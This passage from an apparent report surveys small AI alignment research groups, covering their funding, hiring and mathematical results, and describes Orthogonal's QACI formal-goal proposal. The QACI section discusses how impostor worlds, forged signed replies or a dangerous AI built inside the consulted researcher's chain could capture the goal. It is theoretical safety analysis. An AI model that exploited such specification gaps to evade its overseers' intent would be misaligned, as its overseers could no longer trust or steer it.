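Z is the number of dimensions in the hypothesis space, W is the number of equations, and R measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors. s depends on the angle at which the set of permitted distributions meets the edge of the space of all distributions, and a shallow angle makes the bound worse. Neither the number of actions nor the number of outcomes appears in the bound, so the learner can handle problems with a great many of both. Kosoy also proved lower bounds for particular cases, which limit how much any other algorithm could improve on this one.

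Appel presented the next result at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2025. It replaces Z² with Z, which makes the bound ten times smaller for a problem with ten-dimensional hypotheses. More importantly, the paper gives a way to tell which problems of this type a learner can solve. Appel and Kosoy define the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the regret a learner may have to accept on a round when its action reveals little about which hypothesis is true. The coefficient is large when no available action either earns close to the guaranteed reward or yields information.

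The coefficient depends on a tolerance ε, which sets how closely a hypothesis must fit the learner's current predictions to remain hard to rule out. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner can make good enough predictions, its regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The exact rate is often unknown. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T.

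The algorithm also needs predictions, and Appel and Kosoy get them by imitating a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds were repeatedly wrong in a way that could be detected using a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it owned more money than the market contains. That is impossible, so the total error must stay small. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, the limit on the paper's scale is about 12 for 1,000 hypotheses and about 19 for a million.

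One extra bettor always wagers that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose the algorithm keeps predicting 0.9 for machine B, which keeps paying 0.8. Both figures lie within the permitted range, so no hypothesis-bettor can profit from the error, and without the extra bettor the algorithm would go on overestimating B's reward. The extra bettor makes money until the prediction comes down.

Appel and Kosoy applied the method to agents that act in episodes, moving between a finite number of situations. With S situations, A actions and episodes of length H, they obtained regret of about H√(S³AT) over T episodes. An earlier bound grew faster, as T^(2/3), so the new one is smaller when T is large enough. After an adjustment for a difference in the two papers' assumptions, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, T must exceed S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten situations and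 two actions.

A second paper from 2025 leaves probabilities out. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion from the laws of physics without assuming anything about the driver. A car at rest might stay where it is or pull away, but it cannot reach full speed at once. The learner therefore predicts a set of possible outcomes, α. If y is what actually happens and h*(x) is the set that the true rule allows in situation x, the prediction is correct when

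y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The set of predicted outcomes must contain what happened and nothing that the true rule forbids. Predicting too few outcomes is an overconfidence mistake, and predicting too many is an underconfidence mistake. The learner may not notice an underconfidence mistake, because it never sees the true rule.

In the ordinary theory, where every situation has one right answer, the number of mistakes either has a fixed limit or can grow in proportion to the number of predictions. Kosoy proved that in ambiguous prediction, some sets of hypotheses lead to mistakes growing roughly as the square root of the number of predictions, and that no other rate between a fixed limit and proportional growth is possible.

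Ambiguity can also make it much harder to limit the number of mistakes. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the labels 0 and 1. Both labels are allowed for every input except one, which always has the label 1, and the learner has to find the exception. If every situation had a single right answer, a learner choosing among 100 hypotheses would need to make at most six mistakes, because each mistake could eliminate at least half of them. Here, a learner that wrongly predicts "only 1" for an ordinary input sees a 0 and eliminates just one hypothesis. Predicting "0 or 1" every time doesn't solve this, because it is a mistake whenever the exceptional input comes up. In the worst case, even the best learner makes 99 mistakes.

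The paper's title page lists Kosoy's affiliations as the Technion and CORAL but gives an ALTER email address for her. The paper later passed a demanding review, and the COLT 2026 *Conference Program* includes a talk on it by Kosoy.

### Can a computer run the algorithms?

A bound on regret does not limit how much computing the learner needs. The COLT 2025 algorithm may need far too much, and its paper leaves the question open. Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak addressed it in October 2026, finding one version of the problem in which the learner needs only polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this version, the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and the true hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting each action to its average outcome.

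Their simpler algorithm keeps a region of action–outcome pairs that it currently regards as possible. It picks the action with the best worst case inside the region, or an action for which the region contains no outcome at all, and repeats it for a block of n rounds. Then it averages the results. If the average lies outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a small number of blocks, about log n, can bring such a surprise. Those blocks may cost up to n each. In the others the action did about as well as expected, apart from random error, and the cost is around √n. With T/n blocks altogether the total is roughly

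n + T/√n

This grows most slowly when n is about T^(2/3), and regret then also grows as T^(2/3). The improved algorithm checks the running average after every round instead of waiting for the end of a block, and stops as soon as the evidence against its region is strong enough. This reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can achieve slower growth, because the problem includes an older one for which √T is known to be the minimum.

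The favourable case is narrow. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. This is a serious limitation, because a simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. The problem is also hard in general when the actions form a many-sided solid or the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would struggle to work out its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case where choosing the action is easy but learning is still hard.

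The result concerns two balls joined by linear equations, a much simpler case than an AI system that has to learn what people want. Kosoy and Pathak call it "a small step" towards solving alignment. It does show that worst-case learning can be computationally feasible, which the earlier papers had left in doubt.

### Looking for a third researcher

After Szucs left, CORAL had two researchers, Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy then sought money for a third on the funding site Manifund, to cover about a year's salary, overheads and conference travel, but the appeal raised nothing.

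In it Kosoy named three areas in which the new researcher might work. The first, compositional learning theory, would explain how learners save effort by exploiting the way the world is built from simpler parts, and perhaps why deep learning generalises so well. The second, a theory of metacognitive agents, would cover how agents reason about their own reasoning and avoid irreversible mistakes. The third was how several agents behave when they are learning about one another. Kosoy acknowledged that CORAL might not find a suitable person, might hire someone who turned out not to be skilled enough, or might choose a direction that failed.

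CORAL had spent about $400,000 over the preceding year, more than the entire Lightspeed grant. The money came from ARIA, SFF, MIRI, the LTFF and a donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures. MIRI and the LTFF had paid their share to Kosoy personally rather than to the group, so she still relied partly on the kind of grant that supports independent researchers, even with two organisations behind her.

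It is hard to say whether a shortage of money or of people held the group back. According to a later note on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, there are more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to take them. Yet when ALTER compiled a list in 2023 of people interested in mathematical alignment research, it received well over 100 responses, though few of the respondents may have had the training. Finding a good candidate would not have been enough anyway, because the appeal brought in no money to pay one.

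By mid-2026 CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027, which ALTER attributed to ARIA, Open Philanthropy and "AISI", presumably Britain's AI Security Institute. ALTER's own funding was tentatively secure until the end of 2028, although its work for RAND had finished. In October Pathak listed CORAL as his only affiliation, and his paper with Kosoy acknowledged support from ARIA and Coefficient Giving.

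Kosoy and Pathak also spent several months discussing the problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. The two researchers proved the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, a model that anyone can pay to use, then improved the bound to √T, the best in CORAL's latest paper. That improvement depended on the notes the two specialists had accumulated over months of preparation. Models also drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of correction.

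## How did Dovetail grow from one researcher's grant into a paid group?

When Altair began looking for colleagues in September 2024, he had a list of open problems, $60,000 from the LTFF, and some experience of leading an unpaid project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field. He had no existing theory to hire for, unlike CORAL, which grew out of a theory that Kosoy and Appel had already worked on together. About a year later, Dovetail had a second leader and money from the British government. In February 2026 one of its fellows released a research paper, which none of the first group had done.

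### Four fellows and $60,000

The grant went into Altair's personal bank account and counted as his income. Its terms allowed him to keep all of it as salary, but he spent it mainly on other people, one of whom he had already been paying with his own money before the grant arrived.

After a 20-minute conversation, Altair spent an hour with each promising applicant looking for possible projects. He then paid them $200 to write a proposal, which he expected to take four to eight hours, and discussed it with them in a second long interview. Of the 14 people who applied, he interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth place went to someone from his AI Safety Camp project. He turned some applicants down because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew too much for him to help them, as he put his own level at about that of a second-year graduate student. He also rejected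 people who seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI and had no particular interest in agency.

The fellows earned $25 an hour, which Altair thought was close to a typical graduate student's pay. He planned on 20 hours a week from each fellow, partly to make the money last and partly because he believed each extra hour spent on a large abstract problem is less productive. By mid-February 2025 he had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for nearly 1,000 hours. They had worked less than he planned, so he could extend the fellowship. He expected another three months to bring total spending to about $60,000, which would use up the grant without any of it going to his own salary.

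Altair also tried to hire contractors to write out two older theorems in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, but decided it would cost far too much. To raise more money, he opened a page for small monthly donations. He asked people whose income came from AI safety donors not to contribute, because taxes and fees would take a share each time the money changed hands.

In the first three months the fellows wrote eight posts for LessWrong, the forum where much agency research appears. Four explained existing work, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas that the writers had not yet made formal. Dovetail's *Our Writings* summarises these and later posts, many of which concern what an observer can infer about the inside of a system from how well it behaves. One example is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, claiming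 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues dispute that the theorem proves this. They object that it shows only that the best regulator doesn't act at random, and that even a regulator which does the same thing in every situation could qualify as a "model". The group explained the theorem in one post and proved a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its surroundings in another.

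Another post discussed lookup tables. In principle, a system could behave exactly like an agent without planning, by storing a response to every possible situation. The table would be enormous, and a large enough table takes a longer program to write down than the calculation it replaces. A limit on program length might therefore rule out such systems, which is one way a theorem could show that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

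### Why were there no papers?

The first fellows published no papers because, in Altair's view, they had no results to report. They spent most of the three months learning the subject, as the participants in his earlier project had. Other three-month programmes in AI safety often lead to papers, but he thought these mostly involved experiments. Someone who trains a small model and measures its behaviour can write up the result even if their hypothesis was wrong, whereas a failed attempt at a proof usually leaves very little to write up. Others were led by someone like a professor with an established laboratory, who could hand out a well-prepared piece of a larger project.

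Altair only partly blamed the subject. He knew of researchers who had reached the kind of result he wanted within three months. He had encouraged the fellows to write explanations, which took time, and he had done research for three years without a result. Winning the grant did little to reassure him, because he had seen others repeatedly win funding for work he considered a poor use of it. He came away slightly more inclined to lead other people's research and do less of his own.

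Altair believed that AI safety researchers publish too little in academic venues and should try harder to make their work accessible to other scientists. But he was aiming for results first, which he would be happy to turn into papers afterwards. He suspected that a more practised academic could have made papers out of what the group already had, but that most of those papers would have wasted readers' time. He acknowledged that aiming for publication might produce more results as well as more papers.

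That possibility deserves more weight than Altair gave it. To write a paper, researchers must settle on a claim and find out whether they can support it, and a group that postpones this may not notice how far it is from having one. But in much of agency research, nobody knows yet what the claim should be. Dovetail says that its problems come without well-defined criteria for success, and that finding the right definitions is part of the problem. The group's later experience fits this explanation better than the idea that three months is too short. Santiago Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025 and finished a paper with several new theorems by 4 February 2026. Cifuentes could start from a theorem that Richens and colleagues had already proved, with its definitions in place.

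### Money from ARIA

Alfred Harwood became the group's second leader. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, he wrote a doctoral thesis in physics at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, and became interested in agency at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. He was probably one of the first fellows, since there were four of them and the page lists four people besides Altair. He may well be the one who came from the camp.

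By September 2025 Harwood and Altair were recruiting together, with money from ARIA. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail among 15 opportunity seeds, awards of up to £500,000 for exploratory projects outside the agency's main programmes. For Dovetail, it names Harwood, who lives in Britain, rather than Altair, who lives near San Francisco. The size of Dovetail's award is unclear.

| | First fellowship, 2024–25 | Second round, 2025–26 | Summer 2026 |
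|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | LTFF, through Altair | ARIA | ARIA |
| Leaders | Altair | Altair and Harwood | Altair and Harwood |
| Fellows | 4 | At least 7 | About 4 to 6 planned |
| Full-time pay for a year | $52,000 ($25 an hour) | £36,000 | £62,400 (£30 an hour) |
| Length | 3 months, then an extension | 10 weeks, with some extended to a year | 10 weeks, extension only if money allowed |
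| Where fellows could live | Anywhere | Anywhere, preferably the UK | UK only |

*Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025) described the ten-week fellowship as a long work trial, after which the group might keep some fellows for a year. This was close to the full-time posts of at least a year that Altair had named as a goal after the first fellowship. He and Harwood also widened the range of applicants, inviting anyone from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and were willing to talk even to people who knew far more mathematics than they did.

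The summer fellowship of 2026 paid 73 per cent more for the same hours. A full-time fellow working 40 hours a week would cost

40 hours × 10 weeks × £30 = £12,000

before any employer's taxes or overheads. Ten weeks at the 2025 rate would have cost about £6,900. A group of four to six full-time fellows would therefore cost between £48,000 and £72,000 in pay, well below the maximum for a seed, though the grant may also have had to support the two leaders. The higher rate may have helped to attract strong mathematicians to a short job with no promise of an extension. It also meant that a given sum bought about 42 per cent fewer hours of research.

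Dovetail told applicants that, because of the grant's conditions, they had to live in the UK, be eligible to work there, and finish by mid-August, which meant starting by 1 June. Applications closed on 17 May, and the leaders expected to need two weeks between a first interview and the start of the job, so the last applicants would have had almost no time to spare. The residence rule excluded most of the people who might have applied to earlier rounds, and the group looked for mathematicians in Britain who were new to the field. In April, a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) invited people with strong mathematical ability to apply whether or not they had worked on AI safety.

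The ten-week limit was probably more damaging than the residence rule. Dovetail estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to see how the concepts of agency research relate to its problems. That would leave four weeks for research, so about £7,200 of the £12,000 would pay for learning. After the first fellowship, Altair had estimated that this took about three months, longer than the whole job. Without extensions, a round like this would be more useful for finding people than for producing theorems. Dovetail told applicants that big results usually take longer than ten weeks, and it asked only for a write-up at the end.

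The August deadline was probably when the original grant ended, since the group had said in 2025 that this money would pay for new members over the next year. But in its 2026 notices the group said it had "recently" received money, so there may have been a second award. It is unclear whether the group found money to keep anyone on after August.

Dovetail's legal form is also unclear. ARIA's list gives Dovetail Research as Harwood's organisation, but a researcher can be listed without having a company or charity. One other entry is a researcher with no organisation, and Kosoy is listed under CORAL, although ARIA had earlier contracted with a fiscal sponsor for her work. Dovetail might be a registered body, an informal group, or a project hosted by another organisation. Several unrelated British companies are also called Dovetail, so the name is little help in finding out.

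### What the fellows worked on

Dovetail describes its research agenda as a series of bets that the safety of an AI system depends largely on general features of its design (such as how strongly it optimises), that mathematics is an efficient way to study these features, and that engineers will be able to apply the conclusions to real systems. By 2026 the group described world models as a running theme of its work.

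Like the first four fellows, those in the second round mostly had separate projects, but more of these projects touched on the same subject. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* listed talks by Cifuentes and four others for January and February 2026. Margot Stakenborg's talk was on world models and how to define them. Léo Cymbalista introduced computational mechanics, a theory of the patterns in random processes, and hoped to use it to say when one process is modelling another. Winter Cross argued that robust agents with finite memory must have some internal structure. Guillermo Martin studied when a reward signal can represent an agent's preferences. Two other fellows studied whether different minds arrive at the same abstractions and which agents a finite machine can describe exactly.

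Cifuentes's project is the easiest to judge, because its starting point was a published theorem with a known weakness.

### The theorem's weak point

Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices in either-or tasks. In the earlier example, a robot raises one arm and then pushes a door 100 times. If it raised its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The value of k at which the robot changes arms shows roughly how often the door opens. This works because the robot can always get back to the door but cannot change how often it opens. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the robot's best chance of success with the left arm is the chance of getting at most k heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. With the right arm, it is the chance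 of getting more than k heads.

When k is 69, the left arm has a 45 per cent chance and the right arm 55 per cent. When k is 70, the left arm has a 54 per cent chance and the right arm 46 per cent. A perfect robot therefore switches from the right arm to the left at exactly 70. A robot with a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent does the same, because at both values the worse arm has less than nine-tenths of the best available chance. With a permitted failure rate of 20 per cent, the robot could raise either arm at both values, so the observer's estimate becomes less precise.

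The theorem's weak point is its assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to some depth, which is true of few real agents. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small selection of goals, about as many as the maximum depth, but these goals are strange. Because the formal language has no way to express counts, "at most 70 openings in 100 pushes" has to be written as a list of every sequence of openings and failures that meets the condition. The whole either-or task contains 2¹⁰⁰ such sequences, or about 10³⁰. One project Dovetail suggested to applicants in 2025 was to find "a more plausible set of goals" that leads to the same conclusion, perhaps by assuming more about the environment.

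There was already some reason to think that a weaker assumption would be enough. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents were good at most goals but failed completely at some, however much training they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell at about the rate the theorem gives for competent agents.

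### What Cifuentes changed

Cifuentes first dealt with agents that act partly at random. If a robot favours one arm without always raising it, the observer can look for the value of k at which its preference changes. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its arm always achieves at least half of the best possible chance, and the observer learns nothing about the door from its choices. When the rate is below one half, the estimate is less accurate than before but still improves as the goals get deeper. For the door, with a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of depth 201, the new limit on the error is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 in the original theorem for an agent that doesn't randomise.

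The next extension covers agents that see only part of their environment, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Surprisingly, the result holds even if every place looks the same to the robot. A robot that wanders at random will eventually find the door and push it, as many times as the task requires. Because there is no time limit, no plan can do better than wandering, and the only decision that matters is which arm to raise first.

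This result is weaker than it sounds, and Cifuentes is open about the reasons. The goals refer to what really happens rather than what the robot observes, so the robot can succeed without knowing it. If the goals referred only to its observations, a robot that saw nothing useful could be perfect without knowing anything about its world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

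The last extension comes closest to the project in Dovetail's advert. Cifuentes replaced the enormous lists with tasks that contain just two sequences. The robot can raise its left arm, and the door must then stay shut on each of the next r pushes. Or it can raise its right arm, and the door must open on each of the next 100. The two chances are

left: 0.3^r and right: 0.7^100

The left arm is the better choice when r is 29 and the right arm when r is 30. A perfect robot would change arms at that point only if the door opened between about 69.8 and 70.3 per cent of the time.

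For an imperfect robot that doesn't randomise, the error in the new method shrinks faster as the tasks get longer. In the original method, raising k by one hardly changes the odds when there are many pushes, so a robot that is allowed some failures can choose either arm over a fairly wide range. In the new method, each extra push on which the door must stay shut cuts the chance to three-tenths of what it was, and the robot soon has to choose correctly. With a hundred times as many pushes, the bound on the error falls about fiftyfold, compared with tenfold for the original.

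Cifuentes also stresses that there are far fewer goals of the new kind. Their number grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. This comparison somewhat overstates the new theorem's advantage, since the original proof didn't use all the goals either. The clearer gain is that each goal is short and easy to state.

These goals don't seem more plausible. At the point where the robot changes arms, each branch has a chance of less than one in a thousand trillion. In the original tasks, the two chances add up to one, so the better arm always offers at least 50 per cent. The new theorem requires the robot to choose well between two things that will practically never happen. An agent that learns by trial and error would never succeed at either, so its training would give it no reason to prefer the likelier one. An agent that already had an accurate model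 could calculate the answer. Assuming competence at such tasks is therefore close to assuming the model whose existence the theorem is meant to prove. Shorter tasks avoid this problem but give a rougher estimate.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same weakness differently. It assumes that no general agent performs equally well at everything, and it separately considers the goals that concern each transition, such as the door opening after a push. An agent may then have a low failure rate for some transitions and a high one for others, and its model may be accurate in some places and poor elsewhere. The paper also looks for evidence in short goals that an agent achieves reliably, rather than very long ones at which it often fails. This is closer to how trained agents behave and to what Dovetail's advert had called for.

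Altair had wanted the field to become more accessible to other researchers, and Cifuentes's paper reached some outside agency research within about four months. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which concerns language models that act as world models for AI agents, cites it, though the citation doesn't show that engineers used the theorem.

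## What did Orthogonal set out to build, and what became of it?

Orthogonal began with a plan, QACI, for writing an AI's goal entirely in mathematics, whereas Dovetail let its fellows choose their own problems. Tamsin Leake announced the Europe-based group on 19 April 2023, according to the forum index *Agent foundations*, and hoped for significant progress within "months to years". By the end of that year, the group had turned the plan into a long series of definitions, but it had not proved that they specify the right goal or designed an AI that could pursue it.

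### A European team inside an American charity

Leake was already working on the idea alone. In February 2023 the LTFF awarded Leake $30,000 for six months of independent research on formal alignment and agent foundations, according to the fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Much more money followed in the second half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced a speculation grant of $275,000 for Orthogonal and $438,000 from Lightspeed Grants, a round that ran alongside SFF's own with different recommenders. The two grants come to $713,000, about twice what ALTER received at the same time, and SFF's table shows no larger Lightspeed award than Orthogonal's. The largest funder of both rounds was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightspeed was meant to be quick, and Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*,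 told applicants the form should take only an hour or two and offered some an answer within 14 days. SFF's own recommenders added nothing to the speculation grant, but they knew the Lightspeed amounts when they decided, so they may have thought Orthogonal had enough.

The money went to Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor of ALTER's American programme. Orthogonal's donation page describes it as "hosted at Ashgro Inc", and Ashgro's tax return for 2023 lists Orthogonal among the charity's own programmes. Under Ashgro's usual terms, Orthogonal would not have been a separate legal entity in Europe or anywhere else.

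It is less clear who worked there. The announcement describes Leake as the founder, but Leake's forum profile says "co-founder and head of research" and lists no other founder. Julia Persson co-wrote the formal account of QACI. In its tax return, reproduced on the website Intellispect, Orthogonal reported a fellowship with three fellows and three mentors, and a research retreat of about two weeks for eight people. It used both to look for long-term members. It also reported 11 technical posts and 10 strategy posts in 2023.

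Ashgro spent $527,410 that year on all its projects and its own administration. If the funders paid their grants in full, Orthogonal still had more than $185,000 to spend at the end of 2023, and probably a good deal more, because some of Ashgro's spending went to other projects. Orthogonal is therefore unlikely to have run out of money by then.

### Why write the goal in mathematics?

Leake, who posts as "carado", divided the task into two parts in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023). The first is to write a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and the second is to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and acts on it. QACI is a proposal for the formal goal.

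Leake wanted such a goal to be made only of mathematics because a formula keeps its meaning whatever the AI learns. If the goal were stated in words, such as "make people happy", the AI would have to connect "happy" to its own concepts, which may change as it learns. An AI that came to understand the brain far better than any human might no longer have a concept that matches ours. One reader objected that an AI's understanding of mathematics could change too. That seems a smaller risk, since people with very different pictures of the world still agree on what a given computer program would output.

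Nobody can define happiness in a formula, so QACI instead defines a way of consulting a person and leaves questions of value to that person. The formula has to refer to only a few things in the physical world, all of them computer files. A file is a string of bits, so it is already a mathematical object. Orthogonal thought this made QACI easier than a standard exercise in the field, specifying an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" has to keep its meaning through every change in the AI's understanding of physics.

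### How QACI works

Suppose a researcher saves a long, distinctive file (the question) on a laptop on Monday, and by Friday has read it and saved a reply. The aim of QACI, or "question-answer counterfactual interval", is to determine what the reply would have been if Monday's file had contained something else. The interval is the time between the question and the reply.

Leake and Persson first need a mathematical description of the world in which this happens. Nobody has a complete one, so they include every world that a universal quantum Turing machine could generate. This is an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm if it starts with the right input. If the physics of our universe is such an algorithm, some input reproduces our universe, including the laptop. They give simpler inputs more weight.

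The next step is to find the file. Leake and Persson define a location by a pair of programs, here called f and g. Program f takes the complete state of a world, ω, and separates it into the file, b, and everything else, τ. Program g puts the two back together:

f(ω) = (b, τ) and g(b, τ) = ω

To change the question, QACI gives g a different file, b′, of the same length:

ω′ = g(b′, τ)

In a toy world of eight bits, the state might be 01101100, with the file as the first three bits, 011, and everything else as 01100. If the new question is 101, the new state is 10101100. For the laptop, f would have to locate the file in a description of every particle in the universe, so it would have to encode how a laptop's memory stores bits.

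QACI then follows the altered world forward to find the reply. Physics gives only probabilities for the future, so this produces a distribution over possible replies. Suppose the question in the new file is whether action A or B is better. The reply might favour A in 60 per cent of the futures and B in 20 per cent, with no valid reply in the rest. In the write-up, distributions may add up to less than 1 to allow for such failures. QACI rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 before the AI uses the replies, which here gives 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B.

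The most important file contains the request "return a good scoring of actions", padded to the right length. The researcher must reply with a piece of formal mathematics that scores every action open to the AI, and QACI discards any other reply. A week is far too short to work out what a superintelligence should do, but the reply can itself use QACI. The researcher can write an expression in which another version of the same person receives a new question and notes on the work so far, and that version can do the same. A chain of these weeks could add up to centuries of reflection, all defined from one week of a real person's life.

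Finally, the AI chooses an action. It can't be certain which location is the right one, so the score of an action a combines them all:

Score(a) = Σ w(h) × s(h, a)

Here h is a hypothesis about where the question is, w(h) is its weight, and s(h, a) is the score that the person found there would give action a. Leake and Persson also consider alternatives to this simple average, including a bargaining rule by "Diffractor", the online name of CORAL's Alex Appel, which might make it harder to gain influence for one set of scores by threatening another. The AI acts only once. Its action is a string of bits, which for a fairly weak AI could be written advice to humans.

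### What if the AI finds the wrong file?

The average makes QACI vulnerable to impostors. Somebody elsewhere in this enormous collection of worlds might create a copy of Monday's file, along with a fake researcher whose replies serve the impostor's ends. Suppose the real researcher scores action A at 0.8 and action B at 0.2, and the impostor scores them at 0 and 1. If the true location has weight w and the impostor's has the rest, then

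Score(A) = 0.8w and Score(B) = 0.2w + (1 − w)

A wins only if w is above 0.625. With more than three-eighths of the weight, the impostor controls the AI.

Leake and Persson build in several protections. They give the AI two very large bodies of data. Its makers assemble one before the question exists and the other afterwards, shortly before launch. These would include the AI's own code, a full explanation of QACI, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. A false location would have to match both, with the question coming before the second. Among the states of a world where f and g work, QACI takes those closest in time, so an attacker gains little by making copies of the file later. QACI also gives less weight to long and slow programs.

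The two equations alone would also allow a g that puts the original file back correctly but returns an entirely different world whenever the file changes. Leake and Persson therefore favour locations where the altered world shares as much of its past as possible with the original.

Replies need a different protection, because a program that searches a whole universe for a reply could make one up. Each genuine reply carries a signature, a long string that takes a great deal of computation to produce. A program that forged a reply would also have to calculate the signature, and would lose most of its weight by taking so long. The calculation must be feasible for the researchers but impossible for a superintelligent AI, by any trick. Leake and Persson suggest one that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones. That works only as long as the AI can't find a shortcut or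 get hold of a quantum computer.

These rules counter particular tricks, but they don't prove that the true location gets most of the weight. The preference for simplicity may even favour an impostor. Under the usual measure, each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an impostor whose location takes ten fewer bits to describe gets about a thousand times as much weight as the true location. Leake and Persson considered tying the location more closely to the AI, for example by also locating its code as it runs, but were not convinced that this would help with the failures that worried them. In a later post, carado called malignancy in the prior, the danger that simplicity weights favour hostile worlds, "a strong crux" of designing a goal. These proposals don't settle the objection, which Leake regarded as serious.

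### Could anything compute the goal?

No computer could calculate these scores directly, because the sum covers infinitely many locations, in worlds that may each be as large as our own, and some of the replies start long chains of further questions. Leake and Persson answer that the AI only has to guess. They define it as a program that looks for an action with a high expected score "within its limited capabilities". Chess players make a similar guess when they judge that an extra queen usually wins, without going through every possible game. An AI with the two bodies of data could likewise infer roughly who the researcher is and what that person would say, and it might recognise that some actions are terrible long before it could calculate any score.

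This is a reasonable defence of the goal, but it moves much of the difficulty to the AI. QACI needs a program that makes honest guesses about a mathematical quantity and acts only on those guesses, and the write-up assumes that one exists. Leake did not expect to get one by adjusting the AI systems of 2023, which Leake thought hardly had goals at all. Someone would have to design a new kind of system. Even then, guesses that are good on average might not be enough. An AI that compares many actions will tend to pick one whose score it has overestimated, and if a superintelligence did this, the mistake could be catastrophic.

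One reader of Leake's plan wanted to see QACI solve an easier problem first, arguing that a sound method should work on small problems before anyone relies on it for the largest one. Orthogonal replied that it had changed the goal to score actions instead of whole worlds. A weak AI could then be useful by producing advice or a textbook without taking control of anything, which lowers the stakes of a first attempt. But the AI would still need to locate the file and predict the researcher, so even the easy version depends on most of the full plan.

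### Is the person up to the job?

Even if the AI finds the right file and predicts the researcher's replies perfectly, its goal still depends on the researcher, who never actually receives the questions. Orthogonal accepted that QACI gives this person power, and regarded that as the method's purpose. The formula contains no other source of values, so if the researcher is cruel, careless or confused, it gives the AI a bad goal.

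The most specific worry is that a dangerous AI could shape the final scores. A reply can contain any mathematics, so it can describe a program and use its output. This would be very useful to someone trying to solve a hard problem, but the program might turn out to be a dangerous AI. Asked about this, Leake conceded that "nothing fundamentally" prevents it and that the user has to be careful. Leake suggested that the researchers in the chain never run programs this way, or wait until they have proved that any program needing a lot of computation is safe. They might also first build, very slowly and carefully, an AI that accepts correction.

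The reply assumes that each researcher in the chain understands the danger and keeps to the rule, and the length of the chain makes this harder. If each week carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake that nobody later corrects, the chance of getting through 100 weeks without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Later versions could check earlier work, which would improve the odds, but they would still be the same person and would likely share the same blind spots.

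Long reflection might also change what the person wants. Leake thinks we should work out our most basic values and then never let them change, while everything else we care about can change to serve them. But Leake also says that people are not coherent enough to have fixed basic values, and that their values drift. QACI relies on such a person to identify those values, starting with notes and working a week at a time. A researcher might well do this better than any formula engineers could write today, but QACI gives no way of knowing beforehand whether one has.

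### After 2023

The last dated evidence of research by the group is the fellowship, the retreat and the 21 posts in Ashgro's tax return for 2023. The return doesn't date each post. Its examples are the formal write-up of QACI and a strategy post on biases in how people discuss AI risk. Cause IQ, another website that reproduces the return, added it in January 2025, but the work was done in 2023. Leake's post on malign priors came after the formal write-up and may be more recent than anything in the return.

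Orthogonal is the first programme listed in Ashgro's 2023 return. Ashgro's return for 2024, which Siviq reproduces, includes a full description of a different project, Apart Research, with spending of $520,593. This is weak evidence about what happened to Orthogonal, because charities have to give details of only their largest programmes on the form, and Ashgro's total spending had grown fivefold.

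Neither Leake nor Ashgro appears to have announced that Orthogonal closed or said where its researchers went. Online directories still listed it under Leake's leadership in March 2026, though such entries can be out of date. In Orthogonal's announcement, Leake called unlisted posts "a reasonable default", so the public record may also omit writing that only people with the link could find.

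## Why was Aligned AI founded as a company, and what did it produce?

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022. Like Leake at Orthogonal, they wanted to give AI systems the right goals, but they planned to pay for the work by selling it, first to businesses using the limited AI of the time. They hoped their methods would be widely used before anyone built much more capable AI.

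### Why not a charity?

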